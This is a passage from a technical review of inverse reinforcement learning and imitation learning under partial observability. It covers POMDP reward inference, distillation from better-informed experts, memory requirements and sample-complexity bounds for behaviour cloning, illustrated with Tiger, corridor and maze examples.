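The answer changes if the bit stays fixed for a whole run and the machine must keep trying until it matches. A memoryless machine that always chooses 1 never finishes in 30 per cent of runs. Copying the expert's frequencies takes 2 tries on average, while the best memoryless policy chooses 1 with probability 0.60 and averages 1.92. Copying does fairly well here, but the best probability depends on the task rather than on how often the expert chose each action. A deterministic policy that remembers its first attempt does better than either mixture, because it can try 1 and then 0, which takes 1.3 tries on average.

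Some designers want to reproduce the frequencies. For example, simulated pedestrians for testing a self-driving car should cross the road about as often as real ones. In most other projects, the designer can use the frequencies to estimate how often each hidden circumstance occurs, then plan the machine's policy with that estimate.

Repeated choices can help distinguish a hidden circumstance from a random expert. An expert who chose 1 at random with probability 0.7 would make the same choice all five times in only 17 per cent of five-choice runs. If the choices are identical in nearly every run, something missing from the record probably stayed fixed during each run. This check cannot detect a hidden bit that changes at random before every decision, because such a bit produces the same record as a random expert.

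### When the expert has the same partial view

An expert who has the same sensors as the machine can still choose actions deterministically, either from a belief about the hidden state or with a finite-state controller. Choi and Kim assume such an expert and extend the classical IRL algorithms to POMDPs for two forms of data.

Sometimes the expert's controller is already available, as when engineers have written the rules for a spoken dialogue system by hand without stating the reward behind them. The learner needs a reward under which this controller is at least as good as every alternative. There are infinitely many alternatives, so Choi and Kim compare the controller only with small modifications of itself, at beliefs that the expert reaches. Each comparison is linear in the reward, so a linear program can find the reward that maximizes the expert's total advantage minus a penalty for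 rewards with many non-zero entries.

The difficulty is the number of modifications. For a controller with N nodes, A actions and Z observations, changing a node's action and all its outgoing arrows in every possible way gives N · A · N^Z alternatives. The witness theorem from POMDP planning shows that changing one arrow at a time is enough, which gives at most N² · Z alternatives if the expert uses every action. On Heaven/Hell, a navigation problem with 20 states and 11 observations, this reduces the number of alternatives from 4.6 × 10¹⁵ to 3,260, and the linear program takes 6 seconds.

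In four of the five test problems, the optimal policy for the learned reward earned as much as the expert's policy under the true reward. In the fifth, where a rover samples rocks, their returns under the true reward differed by 13.42, although both policies were equally good under the learned reward. A planner can therefore find a worse policy than the expert's even when the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward.

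More often, the learner has only a record of the expert's actions and observations. Choi and Kim use the belief update to reconstruct what the expert believed at each step, then average the features over that belief:

φ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) φ(s, a)

With these averages, the fitting loop works as it does in an MDP, except that each iteration has to solve a POMDP. Abbeel and Ng's method can end by randomly mixing several policies to match the expert's averages. Choi and Kim drop this step because they cannot recover a reward that produces the mixture. They instead return the reward whose optimal policy comes closest to the expert's averages, and that policy is a deterministic controller.

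Their test problems have between 2 and 129 states. Osa and colleagues attribute the simplicity of these benchmarks to the difficulty of the computations.

### How model errors distort the expert's beliefs

The learner reconstructs the expert's beliefs with its own transition and observation models, so an error in either model changes what the expert seems to have believed. Tiger, one of Choi and Kim's test problems, illustrates this. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening that door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85.

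To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below assume that opening a door ends the run and that there is no discounting. The best rule is then to listen until one side has produced three more sounds than the other. A learner watches an expert follow this rule and tries to infer the penalty for opening the tiger's door.

| Accuracy of listening that the learner assumes | Belief it attributes to the expert when the expert opens a door | Cost of the tiger that explains the rule |
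|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.927 | 26 to 63 |
| 0.85 (correct) | 0.995 | 53 to 316 |
| 0.95 | 0.9999 | 419 to about 8,000 |

If the learner overestimates the expert's hearing, it concludes that the expert was almost certain and kept listening anyway, which makes sense only if the penalty for the tiger is extremely large. If the learner underestimates the expert's hearing, the expert seems to have taken bigger risks than they did. In both cases, the true penalty of 100 lies outside the inferred range.

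Errors in the transition model have similar effects. In the corridor, a driver with only the star sensor presses EAST twice without reaching the star. With the correct slip rate, the driver's belief that it is in square 4 is 0.74. A learner that assumes the wheels never slip sets this belief to 1. If the driver then presses WEST and still doesn't reach the star, which happens about a third of the time, the learner's model gives this observation a probability of zero, and the belief update fails because it divides by zero. Giving every possible slip a small positive probability avoids this failure, but the beliefs will still be wrong if that probability is wrong.

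### Inferring the expert's beliefs and reward together

Inverse rational control does not assume that the expert has a correct model. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, the reward, the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities all depend on unknown parameters:

θ = (θ_reward, θ_transition, θ_observation)

For each candidate θ, the method solves the POMDP that the expert would face if the world worked as θ describes. The solution is a policy that takes the highest-value action for each belief. The method then searches for the θ most probable given the recorded behaviour.

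The analyst often cannot record what the expert observed, even if the data include the true state, and this can also make a deterministic expert look random. In the simplified Tiger problem, the expert opens a door after the third sound if all three agree, which happens in 62 per cent of runs, and otherwise listens again. If the data include the actions but not the sounds, the expert seems to decide at random after listening three times. The learner has to consider all the sounds the expert might have heard, weighted by their probabilities.

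Estimating more parameters also gives more ways to explain the same behaviour. All three rows of the Tiger table fit the expert's rule, so we cannot tell from the rule alone whether the expert has poor hearing and little fear of the tiger, or excellent hearing and great fear. Demonstrations with different known rewards would help to distinguish these explanations, just as Reddy and colleagues used training tasks with known rewards to help identify mistaken beliefs about dynamics.

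A designer may prefer to correct the expert's mistaken beliefs rather than copy them. Inverse rational control allows this because the machine can combine the inferred reward with its own, more accurate transition and observation models. The resulting policy may differ from the expert's.

### How much memory copying an expert requires

A machine that only has to copy an expert who sees the same observations may need to remember much less than a full belief about the hidden state. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*. Two histories can share a memory state if the expert acts the same way after both, now and after any further actions and observations that could follow both. If this relation divides the histories into consistent groups, the machine only has to remember which group its history is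 in.

In one simulated task, a robot sees two cues, one for how to grasp an object and one for where to put it. It then waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it. During the waits, the expert does the same thing whatever the cues were, so choosing the current action requires no memory. But the robot has to remember both cues (2 bits) until it grasps the object, then only the placement cue (1 bit) until it places the object, and nothing afterwards. If the robot could see the placement cue again just before using it, it would not have to remember that cue.

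Details of the world that don't affect the expert's choice of action add little to this requirement. In one task, the object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, which changed how the arm moved but not which action the expert chose. The learned memory held at most 0.10 bits during the grasp. A learner that also had to identify the mass stored up to 8.7 bits.

Training does not reliably succeed with the minimum memory, however. Li and colleagues did 24 training runs at each memory size on a task that requires 3 bits, or at least eight memory states. No run with eight states learned to keep all the information, but 15 runs with 16 states did, as did 23 runs with 24 states. A designer should therefore provide more memory than the theory requires.

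Long delays are also a problem, because the expert's behaviour during the wait gives the learner no training signal for remembering. Li and colleagues added a training objective that predicts the expert's later actions. When the robot learned from images at the task's longest delay, successful runs on new random seeds rose from 0 of 8 to 6 of 8, and the task completion rate rose from 8 to 57 per cent. On a separate memory benchmark with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 runs that required remembering 2 or 3 bits succeeded.

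The theory assumes that the history of observations and actions determines the expert's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to an expert with private information. In the hidden-bit example, memory wouldn't help a machine whose observations never depend on the bit.

### When the expert sees more than the machine

An expert who sees more than the machine may never demonstrate the actions the machine needs to learn. In Tiger, an expert who can see through the doors opens the safe one immediately, so the demonstrations never include listening. A machine that copies the expert without seeing the tiger opens each door half the time and earns −45 on average. It would earn 5.2 if it listened until it had heard the tiger three more times behind one door than behind the other.

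IRL has an advantage over copying here, because a machine with the right reward can plan to listen even if the expert never did. But the expert's choices show only that the right door is better than the tiger's door, so the penalty for opening the tiger's door could be almost anything. If the learner settles on a penalty of 1, the machine opens a door after a single sound and averages −7.5 under the true reward. An expert who has to rely on listening reveals that the penalty is between 53 and 316. So if the machine will have limited sensors, demonstrations from an expert who uses the same sensors can be more informative, even if that expert performs worse.

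### Causal entropy with partial observation

*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, by Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, gives the most detailed test of this mismatch in IRL. As in the fully observed case, the learner searches for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectation, but here the policy can use only the machine's observations.

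Let μ(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s, and ν(s, a) the discounted number of times the agent takes action a there. The feature expectation is linear in ν, and the causal entropy is

H = −Σₛ,ₐ ν(s, a) · log( ν(s, a) / μ(s) )

This function is concave, so with full observation a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. Under partial observation, the policy σ(z, a) gives the probability of action a for observation z, which adds the condition

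ν(s, a) = μ(s) · Σ_z O(z | s) σ(z, a)

The learner has to find both μ and σ, and this equation multiplies them. The set of solutions is therefore no longer convex, so the average of two valid solutions may not be valid.

The two-state example from the section on policy classes shows why. Action A always leads to the first state and action B to the second, and the states look identical. Suppose the agent starts in either state with equal probability and the discount factor is 0.9. Always taking A and always taking B are both valid policies. If the learner averages their visit counts, the result describes an agent that takes A on 95 per cent of its visits to the first state and B on 95 per cent of its visits to the second, which is possible only if the agent can tell the states apart.

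Djeumou and colleagues handle the product by repeated approximation:

1. They replace the product with a linear approximation around the current policy and limit how far each action probability can move.
2. They solve the resulting linear program to get a new policy.
3. They calculate the new policy's true visit counts and accept the policy only if the true objective has improved. Otherwise, they reduce the allowed movement and try again.

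An outer loop adjusts the reward weights as in ordinary feature matching. The search starts from equal action probabilities and finds only a local optimum. Each step can multiply or divide a probability only by a limited factor, so no action's probability reaches zero and all the learned policies are stochastic.

The method can also require the policy to satisfy a task specification written in temporal logic, such as "never enter a trap state", with at least a given probability. It handles policies with memory by using the conversion described earlier, which turns a finite-state controller into a memoryless policy for a larger problem.

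### The maze experiment

The main test is a maze of 14 states (the table of planning results lists 17), in which a move slips with probability 0.1. The agent senses only the walls around it, so six cells look the same. It has to reach an exit quickly and avoid trap states. The reward has three features, for time, the exit and the traps.

Djeumou and colleagues used 10 demonstrations from each of two simulated experts. One saw the full state, while the other had the learner's partial view and a controller with 15 memory nodes. The learner had either no memory or 10 memory nodes.

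Without a task specification, memoryless policies performed 57 per cent worse when learned from the better-informed expert than when learned from the expert with the same observations as the policies. For policies with memory, the loss was 18 per cent. The experiment had no deterministic learned policies, so it cannot show whether randomness reduced the loss or contributed to it.

The two experts performed almost equally well, earning 48.22 with full information and 47.83 without it, so the memoryless learner's large loss does not reflect a large difference in skill. A more likely cause is that the better-informed expert made choices that a memoryless machine could not reproduce.

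Memory also helped when the reward was known. The best memoryless policy that the method found earned 39.24, and the best one with 10 memory nodes earned 46.32. A belief-based planner earned 47.83, so memory closed about 80 per cent of the gap between the memoryless policy and the planner.

When the learner also had to avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9, its performance was almost the same with either expert. This is encouraging for designers who can state such a rule, but traps are one of the three reward features, so the rule gives the learner some information about the reward it is supposed to infer. A designer who does not know which states are dangerous could not write this rule.

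The method handled other problems with tens of thousands of states, but the largest took about an hour. The method still requires known transition and observation models.

### Copying an expert with full access to the state

Robotics researchers often train an expert in a simulator that reveals the full state, then train a second policy to imitate the expert using only the robot's sensors. This method, called *distillation*, doesn't fit a reward, but as in IRL, the expert can see more than the learner.

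Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, analyse an idealised version in which the machine draws a possible state from its belief and does what the expert would do there. In the hidden-bit example, this is exactly the policy that is right 58 per cent of the time. If returns lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the loss compared with the expert is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the *action-prediction error*:

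1 − (the probability of the expert's most likely action, given the machine's belief)

The hidden bit gives an error of 0.3, which limits the loss to 0.6; the actual loss is 0.42. If the expert took the same action for both values of the bit, the error would be zero, even though the machine still couldn't determine the bit. Uncertainty about the state therefore matters only if it creates uncertainty about the expert's action. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) similarly warns that the distilled policy may imitate poorly if the expert acts very differently in different states.

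Random dynamics make the problem worse. Suppose a sensor correctly identifies one of two equally likely states 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If the state never changes, the belief rises from 0.9 after one reading to 0.999 after three matching readings. If the state is redrawn at random before each reading, earlier readings don't help, and the belief never exceeds 0.9. Song and colleagues prove that distillation can approach the expert's performance when transitions are deterministic and sensor errors are rare. They also construct a problem with random transitions in which any policy limited to the sensors departs further from the expert's behaviour as the task gets longer, up to a ceiling.

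The experiments used simulated walking and running tasks, in which the policy received the three most recent images. In this version of distillation, the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches. With deterministic dynamics, distillation performed best and trained faster than reinforcement learning without access to the state. With noise added to the motors, reinforcement learning did better than distillation at the higher noise levels. Giving the policy more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help distillation.

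This suggests that when actions have very random effects, a designer should fit a reward and plan with the machine's own sensors instead of copying a better-informed expert. The evidence is indirect, because the reinforcement learner in these experiments had the true reward, while an IRL learner would have to infer it from demonstrations. The Tiger example shows how much those demonstrations may leave out.

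Changing the expert can also help. Song and colleagues trained several experts with different amounts of motor noise, then distilled each one into a policy for a robot with noise of standard deviation 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise than this had lower action-prediction errors than the expert trained at 0.2 and produced better policies, by a wide margin on one task and a small one on the other. This is probably because they acted more alike in similar states, so confusing those states mattered less. The benefit disappeared when the robot's dynamics were deterministic.

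### When memory copies the expert's information

A policy with memory can seem to overcome information asymmetry without doing so. Suppose the hidden bit stays fixed for ten decisions, and a policy learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's next action from the previous one. After the expert's first action, the policy can predict the rest by repeating that action. It is right 97 per cent of the time on the recorded demonstrations, even though it cannot see the bit.

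In deployment, the previous action is the machine's own guess. If the machine starts with 1 and then repeats itself, it always chooses 1 and matches the bit only 70 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues call this a *latching effect*. It arises because the recorded actions contain the expert's private information. Adding memory, which worked in the maze, can therefore make a policy look much better on demonstrations than it is.

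One solution is to have the expert label situations that the learner has reached by itself, as in the distillation used in the walking experiments. The learner's previous action then contains no information about the bit, and the policy stops relying on that action. If the expert is unavailable, the designer can leave past actions out of the policy's input, or test the policy on runs where it chooses every action itself.

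### Gaps in the demonstrations

Sometimes the expert sees everything, but the learner sees only part of the demonstration. For instance, a robot watching two patrollers from a doorway loses sight of them when they turn a corner. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes IRL\*, a method for such *occluded* demonstrations that computes the feature expectations over the visible states only. In a patrolling task, the learner then uses the inferred rewards to predict where each patroller will be, even when they are out of sight.

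When some states are hidden, the learner has to exclude them from its own predictions as well as from the expert's data. Suppose a wall hides square 4 of the corridor. The fallible driver with the camera takes 2.10 steps per run on average, 1.60 of them in visible squares. A learner that compares those 1.60 steps with its model's prediction for whole runs concludes that the driver makes very few mistakes. With the softmax based on Q\*, it fits a penalty of about 3.5 per step instead of 1. If it counts only visible steps in both the data and its predictions, it recovers the correct penalty.

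The robot's best policy class does not change, because the wall blocks the recording, not the robot's sensors. But the learner has no direct evidence about what the driver does in square 4. If square 4 contained something the driver wanted to avoid, the learner could infer this only from how the driver behaved elsewhere.

### Estimating what the record leaves out

Missing information is harder to correct for when nobody knows it is missing. Benac and colleagues give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B for everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, standard IRL ranks B as the better treatment and models the doctors as making a mistake in 25 per cent of cases.

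The method estimates how much missing information it would take to make the expert's choices look optimal. It first fits a single reward to all the recorded data. It then holds that reward fixed and adds adjustments for each run, with a penalty that keeps them few and small. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing from the record, and their location shows where it may be missing.

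The tests used simulated navigation tasks with 500 expert runs each, in which the expert saw hidden information that determined whether to turn left or right. The accuracy figures are for the places where the expert had to choose.

| What the hidden information determines | Accuracy of standard IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
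| Two turns, always in the same direction | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two turns, chosen separately | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |

The adjustments were about the same size for one turn and for two linked turns, because both cases require one hidden bit. They were more than twice as large for two separate turns, which require two bits.

Benac and colleagues also applied the method to real treatment decisions for low blood pressure in intensive care. The average size of the adjustments was 13.66 when the learner used only the time, 13.56 when it also used variables that predicted the treatment poorly, and 5.63 when it used all 14 recorded clinical variables. With all 14 variables, the adjustments raised accuracy from 63 to 89 per cent.

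These accuracy gains don't show that the method predicts new decisions better, because the learner fits the adjustments to the same runs it then explains. In the intensive care data, it could use as many as 120 numbers for each patient's stay. The size of the adjustments is more informative, but interpreting it requires assuming that the experts acted almost optimally. A doctor who really did choose at random would also require large adjustments, and the data alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

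The locations of the adjustments are still useful for choosing a policy. If the adjustments cluster around one decision, the designer can ask the experts what they were looking at and add a sensor for it. A deterministic policy may then be enough. If the machine can't have that sensor, the designer can include the missing information in the model as a hidden state and plan for it. The experts should also say how bad a wrong choice would be there, because they could see the answer and may never have made a wrong choice in their demonstrations.

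## How many demonstrations each policy class needs

Copying a deterministic expert takes fewer demonstrations than copying a stochastic one, but a stochastic expert's demonstrations can reveal more about the reward. The number a project needs therefore depends on whether the designer wants to copy the expert's behaviour or recover the reward behind it.

### A single state

Suppose an expert always faces the same state and chooses between two actions. If the designer knows that the expert is deterministic, one visit reveals the whole policy. If the expert may randomise, the learner has to estimate a probability. Estimating a probability of 50 per cent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes

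n = 1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 visits

Getting within 1 point takes about 9,600 visits.

One visit is enough only because the designer assumed a deterministic expert. Testing that assumption takes more visits. The designer must see the same choice 59 times in a row to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a second action that the expert takes 5 per cent of the time.

### Shared rewards and long histories

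With many states, the number of demonstrations needed depends on whether data from one state help estimate the policy in another. For example, the fallible driver with the overhead camera presses the wrong button 13 per cent of the time in square 2 and 29 per cent in squares 1 and 4. A learner that treats the squares separately needs about 635 runs to estimate all three probabilities to within 5 percentage points, mainly because the driver visits square 4 only about once every two runs.

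If the learner instead assumes a softmax with one unknown penalty per step, every press helps estimate the same number, and about 130 runs are enough. The learner can also use the reward to predict what the expert would do in squares missing from the data. But both benefits depend on the behaviour model being right, and the driver who always presses EAST would mislead this learner no matter how many runs it had.

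Conditioning a policy on histories increases the number of demonstrations needed. A learner with a separate rule for every history has to see each of them, and most long histories never occur twice.

### Copying a deterministic expert

*Behaviour cloning* copies the expert's actions by supervised learning and never fits a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove bounds on how much return it loses, under four assumptions:

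- The learner chooses from a finite class Π of policies that includes the expert's own.
- It has n complete, independent runs.
- It picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest likelihood, which is the same as minimising the log loss.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R.

The expert need not be optimal, and the learner need not know the transition probabilities. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

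expert's return − learner's return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The proof compares whole runs in which the expert and the learner start together and face the same random events. Their runs are identical until they first choose different actions, and after that the learner can lose at most R. The learner's expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability that they ever disagree, and a high likelihood on complete runs keeps this probability small. Older analyses bounded the error at each step and assumed that one mistake could ruin the rest of the run, which added a factor of H, the number of steps.

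The bound also covers experts with memory if the history counts as the state. The table gives the number of runs that guarantees a loss of at most 5 per cent of R with 95 per cent confidence, for two actions and two observations.

| Class of deterministic policies | Number of policies | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 4 | 810 |
| Controller with three memory nodes | 5,832 | 1,980 |
| Memoryless, with a separate rule for each of ten steps | 2²⁰ | 2,810 |
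| Window of the last three actions and observations | 2⁶⁴ | 7,690 |
| Separate choice for every ten-step history | 2 to the power of about a million | 116 million |

These figures are calculated from the bound, and their ratios are more useful than their absolute values. For the memoryless class, the learner only has to see each observation once. An observation that occurs in 5 per cent of runs has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 59 runs, so about 60 runs would be enough instead of 810. The order of the rows still shows that a small controller needs far fewer demonstrations than a window with the same reach, provided that the expert acts like such a controller.

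The designer should count runs rather than steps, because the steps within a run depend on each other and a longer run does not necessarily reduce the error. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals H, and the number of runs needed for a given loss grows in proportion to H. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, that number grows with H², because the logarithm of the number of policies also grows with H.

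Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/n rate in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times H/n on average, even if it knows the transitions and can ask the expert for advice during its own runs.

In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, loss did not increase significantly as runs got longer, once they had scaled the rewards to keep the total constant. Loss did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex expert policy, which made the policy class effectively larger.

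### Copying a stochastic expert

For a stochastic expert, the main term of the bound is

√( 12σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

There is also a second term proportional to R · log n · log(|Π|/δ) / n, whose constant the theorem does not specify. The variance σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the return:

σ² = Σₜ E[ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) )² ]

Here V is the expert's expected return before choosing an action, and Q is the expected return after choosing it. Randomness in the environment does not count towards σ². For the fallible driver, the number of steps per run has a variance of 2.55. Wheel slips contribute 1.00 of this and the random starting square 0.55. The presses contribute the remaining 0.99 or so, which is σ². An expert who chooses randomly between equally good actions has a σ² of zero.

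The next table uses a class of 2²⁰ policies and 95 per cent confidence. The stochastic rows include only the main term of the bound, so they understate the number of demonstrations the full bound requires.

| Expert | Runs for a loss of 5% of R | Runs for a loss of 1% of R |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2,810 | 14,040 |
| Stochastic, σ = 0.1R | 810 | 20,230 |
| Stochastic, σ = 0.5R (the largest possible) | 20,230 | 505,760 |

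Cutting the permitted loss to a fifth requires five times as many runs if the expert is deterministic and 25 times as many if it is stochastic. The term omitted from the figure of 810 may be larger than the term included, so the figure does not show that a slightly random expert is easier to copy than a deterministic one.

The slower rate is also unavoidable in general. For any σ² between H and H², Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three states and two actions in which every algorithm has at least a one-in-eight chance of losing at least a constant times √(σ²/n). Asking the expert for advice does not help here either.

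*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves a faster rate for the loss averaged over possible datasets. If the learner copies the observed frequencies in each state, this average shrinks at a rate of about 1/N for N runs, even with a stochastic expert. The slower rate is also correct, but it applies to the loss from a single dataset. Suppose an expert tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. After 100 demonstrations, the learner's estimate of the probability is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so it earns about 0.05 more or less than the expert. These gains and losses cancel when averaged over many datasets, but a designer has only one, so the slower rate is the better guide for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

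None of these bounds covers reward recovery. A learner can clone a policy that matches the expert's return exactly and still not know what reward function the expert was optimizing.

### What a known transition model adds

Cloning ignores transition probabilities, while most IRL methods need them. Rajaraman and colleagues measure what that knowledge is worth when the policy can differ at every step and each step earns up to 1. With S states and a deterministic expert, the average loss is of the following order:

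| What the learner knows | Loss of the best known method | Loss that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Demonstrations and transition probabilities | The smaller of SH^(3/2)/N and H√(S/N) | SH/N |

With 20 states and 100 steps, reducing the loss to 1 out of a possible 100 takes about 200,000 runs without the transition model and 20,000 with it, ignoring constants. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) later proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no method can avoid a loss of order H^(3/2)/N if there are at least three states, so the known method's dependence on H can't be improved.

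The improved method needs fewer demonstrations because it better handles states that the demonstrations missed. Without a transition model, a learner has no information about what the expert would do in those states or where each action leads, so one wrong action can spoil the rest of the run. The improved method splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the first half. It then uses the second half to estimate how often the expert takes each action after entering a state that the first half missed, and uses the transition model to find a policy with similar frequencies.

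Copying the known actions first matters because averages estimated from runs are noisy even when the expert is deterministic. Nine runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the flawless driver in all three squares, which reveals the driver's whole policy. But estimating this driver's average number of steps to within 0.05 takes about 1,180 runs, because the wheels slip and the starting square varies. Given the slip rate, a learner can calculate the average directly from the driver's presses. Ordinary feature matching estimates it from the runs instead, which loses much of the advantage of a deterministic expert.

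For stochastic experts, the 2020 article proves no such saving. Its best guarantee with known transitions is the same as without them.

### Demonstrations and environment samples in IRL

Sample-complexity results for IRL often count *environment samples* rather than demonstrations. A demonstration shows which action the expert takes in a state, while an environment sample shows the state that follows an action, including actions the expert would never take.

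In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) also have a different target. They aim to recover the whole feasible reward set, because finding a single reward that fits is trivial.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many environment samples this takes when the learner can try any action in any state. If the transition probabilities stay the same over time, the number is of order

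H² · S · A / ε² · ( log(1/δ) + S )

where A is the number of actions and ε is the permitted error in the rewards, which lie between −1 and 1. Their main theorems assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so this formula does not count demonstrations at all. With 20 states, 2 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and about 97 per cent confidence, their lower bound comes to about 17,900 samples. Their guarantee for sampling every action equally often comes to about 3.4 billion. The two results have the same order up to logarithmic factors, but the gap between the constants is too wide for planning a budget.

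Two other results also take the expert's policy as given. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that on the order of S² log(SA) samples are enough to find a reward that produces the policy. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) shows that at least S log S samples are necessary when the learner estimates the transitions from observed runs. Both results have an easier goal because one suitable reward is enough.

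Metelli and colleagues show that when the expert is optimal, the learner needs to know only which actions the expert ever takes, not how often. An optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions, so the frequencies contain no information about the reward. If the expert is deterministic, one visit per state is enough. If it takes one of several equally good actions only 1 per cent of the time, the learner needs 299 visits to the state to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that action.

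When the learner has only a fixed dataset, it has to get both kinds of information from the same runs. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that needs a number of runs that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The number also depends on how well the recorded states cover those that matter for judging the reward, so a few demonstrations from states missing from the dataset help more than extra demonstrations of a route it already covers.

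Restricting the reward can increase the number of environment samples needed. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. One action leads to state X 51 per cent of the time and to state Y otherwise, while another leads to each state half the time. If the expert prefers the first action, it must like X at least as much as Y. A learner that estimates the 51 per cent as 49 per cent will conclude that the expert likes Y at least as much as X. Estimating that probability to within 1 percentage point takes about 9,600 trials of the first action. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that tiny errors in the transition model can cause large errors in state-only rewards, while unrestricted reward sets change gradually.

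### Continuous actions

All the counts so far are for a finite set of discrete actions. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, a deterministic expert can be very hard to copy.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain why the bound for cloning no longer helps. One visit to a state still reveals the expert's exact action there, but the learner may never return to that exact state and has to interpolate. They describe a case in which n examples reduce the average error to about 1/n, yet the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability 1. The proof by Foster and colleagues bounds the probability of any disagreement during a run, so it gives no useful bound on the return of a learner that always disagrees slightly.

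Small errors can then grow quickly. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, so the effects of a disturbance die away both under the expert's control and without any control. A learner can predict the expert's actions accurately on the demonstrations. But if its policy is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it acts is at least a constant times

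1.05^H · (best achievable prediction error)

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. For 100 steps the first factor is about 130, and for 200 steps it is about 17,000. Adding random noise to the learner's actions does not help if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth deterministic policy that imitates well on the demonstrations therefore destabilises one of the systems.

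The result applies to IRL as well as cloning if the learner works only from demonstrations. It does not apply if the dynamics are known, because the learner can then restrict its search to policies that keep the system stable. For continuous control, an accurate transition model may therefore help more than additional demonstrations.

Other remedies change the policy or the data. The learner can commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*), or use a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions from random noise and can vary its randomness from state to state. Smooth policies can also work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable without control, however, some problems cause exponentially growing errors for any method that learns from demonstrations alone.

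In a simulation of one of the deliberately difficult systems, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. But every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no control signal, so the remedies only partly worked. The walker that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but its losses did not grow with the length of the run.

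These results qualify the advice to use a deterministic policy for a deterministic expert. With continuous actions, randomness that varies with the state can make an imitator more reliable even though the expert never randomises. The theorems assume a system without random effects, so they do not show how much a randomised policy would help in a noisy environment.

### What random choices reveal about the reward

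A deterministic expert shows which action is best but not by how much. If the expert follows a softmax, the frequencies also reveal differences in value:

β · log( π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

At temperature 1, the driver's 13 per cent error rate in square 2 means EAST is worth about 1.9 more than WEST. A flawless driver would reveal only that EAST is at least as good as WEST.

This information also takes many visits to collect. Estimating the difference in square 2 to within 0.2 takes about 830 visits. If the driver pressed the wrong button only 1 per cent of the time, the same estimate would take about 9,700, because most visits would show the same press. Demonstrations from a stochastic expert therefore provide a lot of information about choices between similar actions but very little about disastrous actions, which the expert almost never takes.

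Even perfect knowledge of the frequencies leaves part of the reward open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which part, for an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value function:

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

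An earlier section used terms of this form to construct rewards that predict the same behaviour. The theorem shows that no other rewards predict it. With S states and A actions, the reward has S · A unknown values and the policy determines S · (A − 1) of them, so S remain free. In the corridor, the three squares without the star have six reward values. The driver's presses determine three, and the other three depend on how much the driver values being in each square.

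A second environment with sufficiently different transition probabilities can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that a different discount factor can do the same. In the corridor, any two different slip rates below 50 per cent will work in theory. But if the rate changes only from 10 to 11 per cent, small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the inferred reward, so a change from 10 to 30 per cent is much safer.

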